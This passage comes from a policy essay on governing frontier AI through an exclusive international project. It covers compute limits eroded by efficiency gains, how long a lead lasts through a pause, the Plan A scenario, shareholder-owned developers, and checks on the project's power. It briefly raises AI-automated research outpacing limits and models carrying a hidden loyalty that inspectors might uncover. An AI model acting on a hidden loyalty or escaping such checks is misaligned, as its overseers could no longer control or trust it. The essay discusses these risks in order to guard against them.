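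Training secretly above the limit would gain a company little if efficiency was growing quickly. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is a tenfold gain, and if efficiency grew sixfold a year, a company could get the same result legally by waiting 15 months. Secret training would be more tempting if efficiency growth had slowed, or if the company wanted to go far beyond the limit. But a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 1,800 sites, which would be very hard to keep secret.

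### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could eventually speed up the search for better methods. Economists describe the effect of research with a number r, where efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r each time total research effort doubles. AI systems that improve their own successors could make progress faster and faster if r is above 1, but progress would gradually slow if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

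An Epoch AI article expects a shortage of training compute to slow this process, but still puts the chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year at about 15 per cent. At that speed, it would take less than five months for a 10^24 run to match a 10^26 run made without those improvements, and no international body could revise its limits fast enough. The project would probably make these gains first because it has better models, but the limit would no longer restrain outsiders much.

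### How fast the limit would have to fall

Governments that lowered the limit over time, as under MAGIC, would have to divide it by g every year to hold capability constant. The limit would halve every seven and a half months at threefold growth, and every two months at sixtyfold. Miotti's yearly reviews might be enough at the slower rate but would be far too infrequent at the faster one.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 now allows more capable models than it did then. After three years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, 10^24 FLOP can achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. One real example is a version of EXAONE 4.0, released by the South Korean company LG in 2025, that has only 1.2 billion weights but scored at least 25 on the index in the MIRI study, compared with 21.5 for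 GPT-4. Its training would have needed almost 140 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. The commenter couldn't explain how such a small model did so well, and tuning to the tests may be part of the reason.

A falling limit would reach computers owned by universities and ordinary businesses within a few years. A well-funded university laboratory with 16 H100s can perform about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days. A limit starting at 10^24 FLOP would fall to that level in 2.6 years if it fell threefold each year, 1.6 years if sixfold and one year if sixteenfold. Many businesses can afford a single H100, and the limit would fall to what one can perform in 100 days after 5.2, 3.2 and 2 years respectively. Better chips would shorten these times. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper.

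Lowering the limit also doesn't affect models that companies trained while it was higher. And since nobody knows g, the rate at which efficiency grows, a fixed schedule for lowering the limit would probably be wrong. If governments cut the limit sixfold each year, they would outlaw more and more harmless work if efficiency only tripled each year, but developers could still build increasingly capable models if it grew sixteenfold. It would be better for the inspecting body to train a model at the limit every few months, using the best methods it knew, and test what the model could do. It could then lower the limit if the results justified it, and abandon the limit once enforcing it meant inspecting ordinary offices.

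### Three illustrations

The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts, and start from a limit of 10^24 FLOP. They assume constant growth and leave out better chips, secret training and automated research. The low case would fit a secretive project whose members also restricted outside research. In the middle case, outsiders could publish and experiment freely but would have little to copy from the project. The high case requires the project to keep selling access to its best models, and outsiders could sustain that case's growth only until they caught up with those models.

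| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency per year | 2 times | 6 times | 20 times |
| Effective compute of a 10^24 run after three years | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Years until it matches an unimproved 10^26 run | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Limit needed after three years to hold capability constant | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Years until that falling limit reaches 16 H100s running for 100 days | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

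## Would capability left outside defeat the project's purpose?

Excluded companies might stay years behind the project and still build models more capable than anything on sale today. Whether that would matter depends on why governments wanted an exclusive project in the first place. The usual argument for one goes like this:

1. Developers that compete to build the most capable AI cut corners on safety, because careful work takes time and a rival could use that time to overtake them.
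2. A sole developer has no rival.
3. A developer without a rival can afford to go slowly.

Governments that want careful development should therefore let a single project build the most capable AI.

### Does competition make developers careless?

A developer can make its models more capable and easier to sell by connecting them to the internet and giving them more compute. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that competition favours unsafe systems. They concede that the safer designs they have in mind could not compete with ordinary models that used more compute, so a company that adopted one on its own would fall behind.

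Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, polled about 100 people at a talk. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), they typically thought that a company that had just automated its own AI research would be three months ahead of its rivals and would slow down by about a month, a third of its lead, to be safer. A show of hands is weak evidence, but roughly 40 per cent of the people polled worked for frontier AI companies.

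OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026 while its rivals carried on, so developers can sometimes pause despite competition. But those pauses lasted weeks, and a serious safety problem might take much longer to solve.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a sole developer has no rival. A law can make the project the only developer allowed to train above some limit, but other companies will keep improving their models below it, and some countries may never adopt the law. Conversely, a project with far more chips than anyone else might have no serious rival even without a law protecting it. MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's proposal, accepts either a legal or a practical monopoly.

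Even a project that could go slowly might hurry, for example because its member governments wanted a return on their money. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends deciding beforehand which risks would halt development. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before starting it. Under MAGIC, researchers would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

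### How capable could outsiders be?

If the project's purpose is to end rivalry, outsiders can have very capable models, as long as the project is confident that nobody will overtake it. It would need to know what outsiders have, because people who can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was ahead, but by then the fear had helped to speed up American missile programmes. Inspections of large data centres and a register of chips would therefore be useful even if they never uncovered a violation.

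If the purpose is to buy time for a pause, the lead has to be longer than the pause. Let L be the project's lead time, meaning the number of months outsiders would need to reach the capability it has now, and let P be the length of the pause. When the project resumes, its remaining lead in months is

L − P

If the project has a four-month lead and pauses for twelve months, outsiders catch up after four months and, if they keep up their pace, are eight months ahead by the end. With a 24-month lead, the project would still be twelve months ahead after the same pause. It could then pause again, but four three-month pauses use up as much of the lead as one twelve-month pause, unless the project advances faster than outsiders between pauses.

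The table applies this to some estimates of present or expected leads.

| Who leads whom | Source of the estimate | Lead in months | Left after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that first automates AI research, over its rivals | Kokotajlo's audience | 3 | −9 |
| Closed models, over open-weight ones | Epoch AI | 4 | −8 |
| United States, over China | Scher and colleagues | 6 | −6 |
| United States and China, over everyone else | Scher and colleagues | About 24 | About 12 |

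These figures suggest that an allied project without China could sustain a pause of a few months but not a year, whereas a project that included China might sustain one for a year. However, three of the four figures are guesses, and none of them describes a joint project.

The project's lead will be hard to measure in months once AI systems do the research. Suppose automated research lets the project achieve in three months what would take human researchers two years. An outsider relying on human researchers would need two years to catch up, but one that had automated its own research might need only three months. The project could therefore lose most of its lead as soon as an outsider automated its research, and it might not notice at the time.

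If the project's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe anywhere, the size of its lead over outsiders hardly matters. Suppose that 18 months from now an outsider will be able to build a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A project with a 24-month lead reached that level six months ago, and one with a four-month lead will reach it in 14 months, but the outsider gets there at the same time in both cases.

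The project can't stop outsiders from reaching a dangerous level of capability by working faster, and it might even help them get there sooner, because they can copy its outputs and learn from its announcements. A long lead would give defenders more time to prepare, but governments would have to keep every outsider below that level to prevent a catastrophe. For some biological risks, that would mean restricting specialised models far smaller than any the project trained.

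### What the proposals are trying to achieve

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to prevent a catastrophe anywhere, so they have to insist on full exclusivity. MacAskill wants at least a short-term monopoly, which would let the project pause for a few months at a time. He expects people to put much more work into safety once AI systems can do research themselves, so he wants the pauses to come after that. But he has become more hesitant about an international project since writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend.

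Both changes of mind weaken the argument for exclusivity. If progress speeds up only modestly, there may be no short period in which a few extra months matter a great deal. And if customers insist on reliable models, competition may hurt careless developers rather than careful ones. MacAskill also worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, but he tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives he considers feasible.

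Belfield's partnership would get its lead from having the newest chips first. That lead could be enough to end rivalry among its members' companies or to allow a short pause. He relies on other institutions to prevent accidents elsewhere. National regulators might eventually have to approve frontier training runs in advance, and an international agency would check that the regulators were doing their job.

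In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the American lead over China without a joint project, to buy time for managing risks and to gain bargaining power. If automated AI research became too dangerous, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down this way would outweigh the drawbacks.

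Scher and colleagues could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because even a slow project would eventually build superintelligence. They want a much longer halt, so the six months the United States could gain by stopping alone would be of little use to them.

### Letting everyone catch up

Developers could also go slowly together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends this in a scenario called Plan A, which it does not present as a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and put off superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

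*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models there, but the models would have to stay below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would hold the ceiling for some years at about the level of the most brilliant humans and have AI systems of that level work on making superintelligence safe.

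Companies would not need a lead under this plan, because their rivals would have to stop at the same ceiling. The leading companies would lose a lot by having to publish their methods, but they would keep their customers and could continue training. Companies that were behind would gain the most.

Some capability would still escape the agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The time needed depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The monitored sites would have about 66 times as many chips as the secret project. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, the secret project could match the largest pre-agreement model after about 2.3 years, assuming that each side's largest training run was proportional to its chips.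 The secret project would still be far behind the monitored companies, and the model it matched might be well below the dangerous level.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the scenario did nothing to stop researchers from discovering a much more efficient way to train AI. Another replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from additional compute (AI Futures Project). But publishing all research would work against this, because anyone with hidden chips could use each new discovery.

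Plan A also has a problem that its critics call "dry tinder". The monitored data centres would hold enormous computing capacity, and if the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly redirect it to the research that the agreement had held back. *Additional research for Plan A*, which credits the objection to Tom Davidson, suggests that a version of the plan could limit the number of chips instead of the algorithms. A joint project would have much the same problem. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's chips in the United States, where a future government might seize them.

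To deter cheating, Plan A relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's data centres. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains almost no procedures for making decisions. In the discussion of that critique, a commenter compares the threat with nuclear deterrence. Russia and the United States can both see a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether an AI system has become too dangerous, and they often disagree. A country might hesitate to bomb data centres over a disputed test result, and its rival would know that (*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*).

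The politics may be harder than the monitoring. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington is least likely to accept the terms that most attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. An agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and self-interest. Friedman's point also applies to Forethought's project, which China could join only as a minority shareholder.

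A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would survive such an agreement. He argued that if the American government believed superintelligence was coming and was dangerous, it would probably take the companies over. Plan A might then become something like two national projects under a shared limit.

If the United States and China both agreed to it, Plan A would do more than an allied monopoly to end their rivalry, because neither would have to accept second place. An allied project, however, could start without China's consent. Neither arrangement would be sure to last indefinitely. Alexander points out that Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 and that the treaty expired in 2026. He also expects better chips and algorithms to make such agreements unenforceable eventually, and a joint project would face the same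 time limit.

### Companies that anyone can own

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The companies' home government would regulate them and promise not to nationalise them. Rival states could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that powerful people who own shares will defend the companies' property rights, and that rivals who share in the profits will be less inclined to race. He considers this model more realistic than a new international body because it resembles the present situation.

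Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether there should be one leading company or several. If there were one, governments could help it get far ahead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips, and the company could buy those competitors. Excluded developers would then be paid for their businesses instead of being banned. If there were several, nobody would be excluded, but Bostrom acknowledges that if one company refused to build a harmful product, another might.

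The version with one company is therefore a privately owned exclusive project, and it needs the same lead over outsiders as a public one. Owning shares might make a rival state less willing to race, but the state would still be able to. A Chinese fund with a large stake would lose money if a Chinese laboratory overtook the company, but the Chinese government might gladly accept that loss to gain the lead.

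Bostrom's strongest argument is about fairness. He compares the model with a project owned by the United States alone, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in the national project, the coefficient across the world's population would be about 0.96, because about 96 per cent of people would have no stake. He puts the coefficient for existing share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. That is still extremely unequal, and a joint project that paid a dividend to non-member countries, as Forethought's would, might well do better.

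### Why should one project be exempt?

If governments ban frontier training because it is too dangerous and then exempt their own project, everyone else can ask for an exemption too. Google could offer to accept the same inspections, and a country outside the project could offer to build an equally secure laboratory. Each exemption would make the next one harder to refuse. A ban without exceptions is easier to defend and police, because any frontier training run would violate it.

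The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best historical evidence that unequal rules can last for decades. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring the bomb. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own weapons. But almost every country did join, and only four countries besides those five have nuclear weapons today. Unequal rules are especially likely to last if the countries that accept them get something in return, which in this case included help with civilian nuclear power.

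The precedent is less reassuring about companies and China. Most countries that signed had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would be giving up its main business. China already has frontier laboratories, and under Belfield's plan it could not join. A joint project could better answer demands for exemptions if it were open to any country that accepted its rules, and if it published the safety standards that justified its special position.

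### Who would stop the project from abusing its power?

A project's lead gives it time to be careful, but also time to misuse its power. If it is 24 months ahead, nobody outside can match its models during that time, whatever it does with them. The AI Futures Project warns that a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Companies and countries outside the project might be the only ones able to resist.

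MacAskill takes this danger seriously, and thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from combining the monopoly with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. His draft treaty would split up the weights and the kill switches, and would have the members set constraints on the AI's basic instructions so that the AI could not be loyal to any single country or person. But the United States could block a constraint it disliked, as it could with other major decisions.

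Strong outsiders would be a poor substitute for such limits. An outsider capable enough to resist an abusive project could also race against a careful one, and might not be trustworthy itself. Outsiders would be more useful as inspectors, because a researcher who examined the project's models could discover a hidden loyalty without owning 290,000 chips. Publishing the models' instructions and test results would help, and would reveal much less than publishing the training methods.

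### Would the rivalry move elsewhere?

Forethought's project might hire several companies, and Hausenloy and colleagues consider splitting MAGIC into a network of fewer than ten laboratories. The companies or laboratories would compete for chips, credit and perhaps the next contract. This competition should be less dangerous than today's, since one board could order all of them to stop on the same day.

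Some competition inside the project might be worth having. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre. If one centre needed 24 months for safety work that several groups could finish in 12, it would use up all of a 24-month lead.

Rivalry between member states would be harder to control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion considered an arrangement in which American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results secret. If someone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know, and either could secretly use it. A joint project would create the same temptation, because researchers from every member country would learn its methods. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the members' own data centres at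 least as closely as those of excluded companies.

An allied project would also leave China as a competitor. Combining the American companies would remove some closer rivals, but a government afraid of losing to Beijing would have much the same reason to hurry as OpenAI and Anthropic have now. Bringing China into the project, or agreeing on a common ceiling with it, would probably do more to relieve that pressure than any further restriction on excluded companies.
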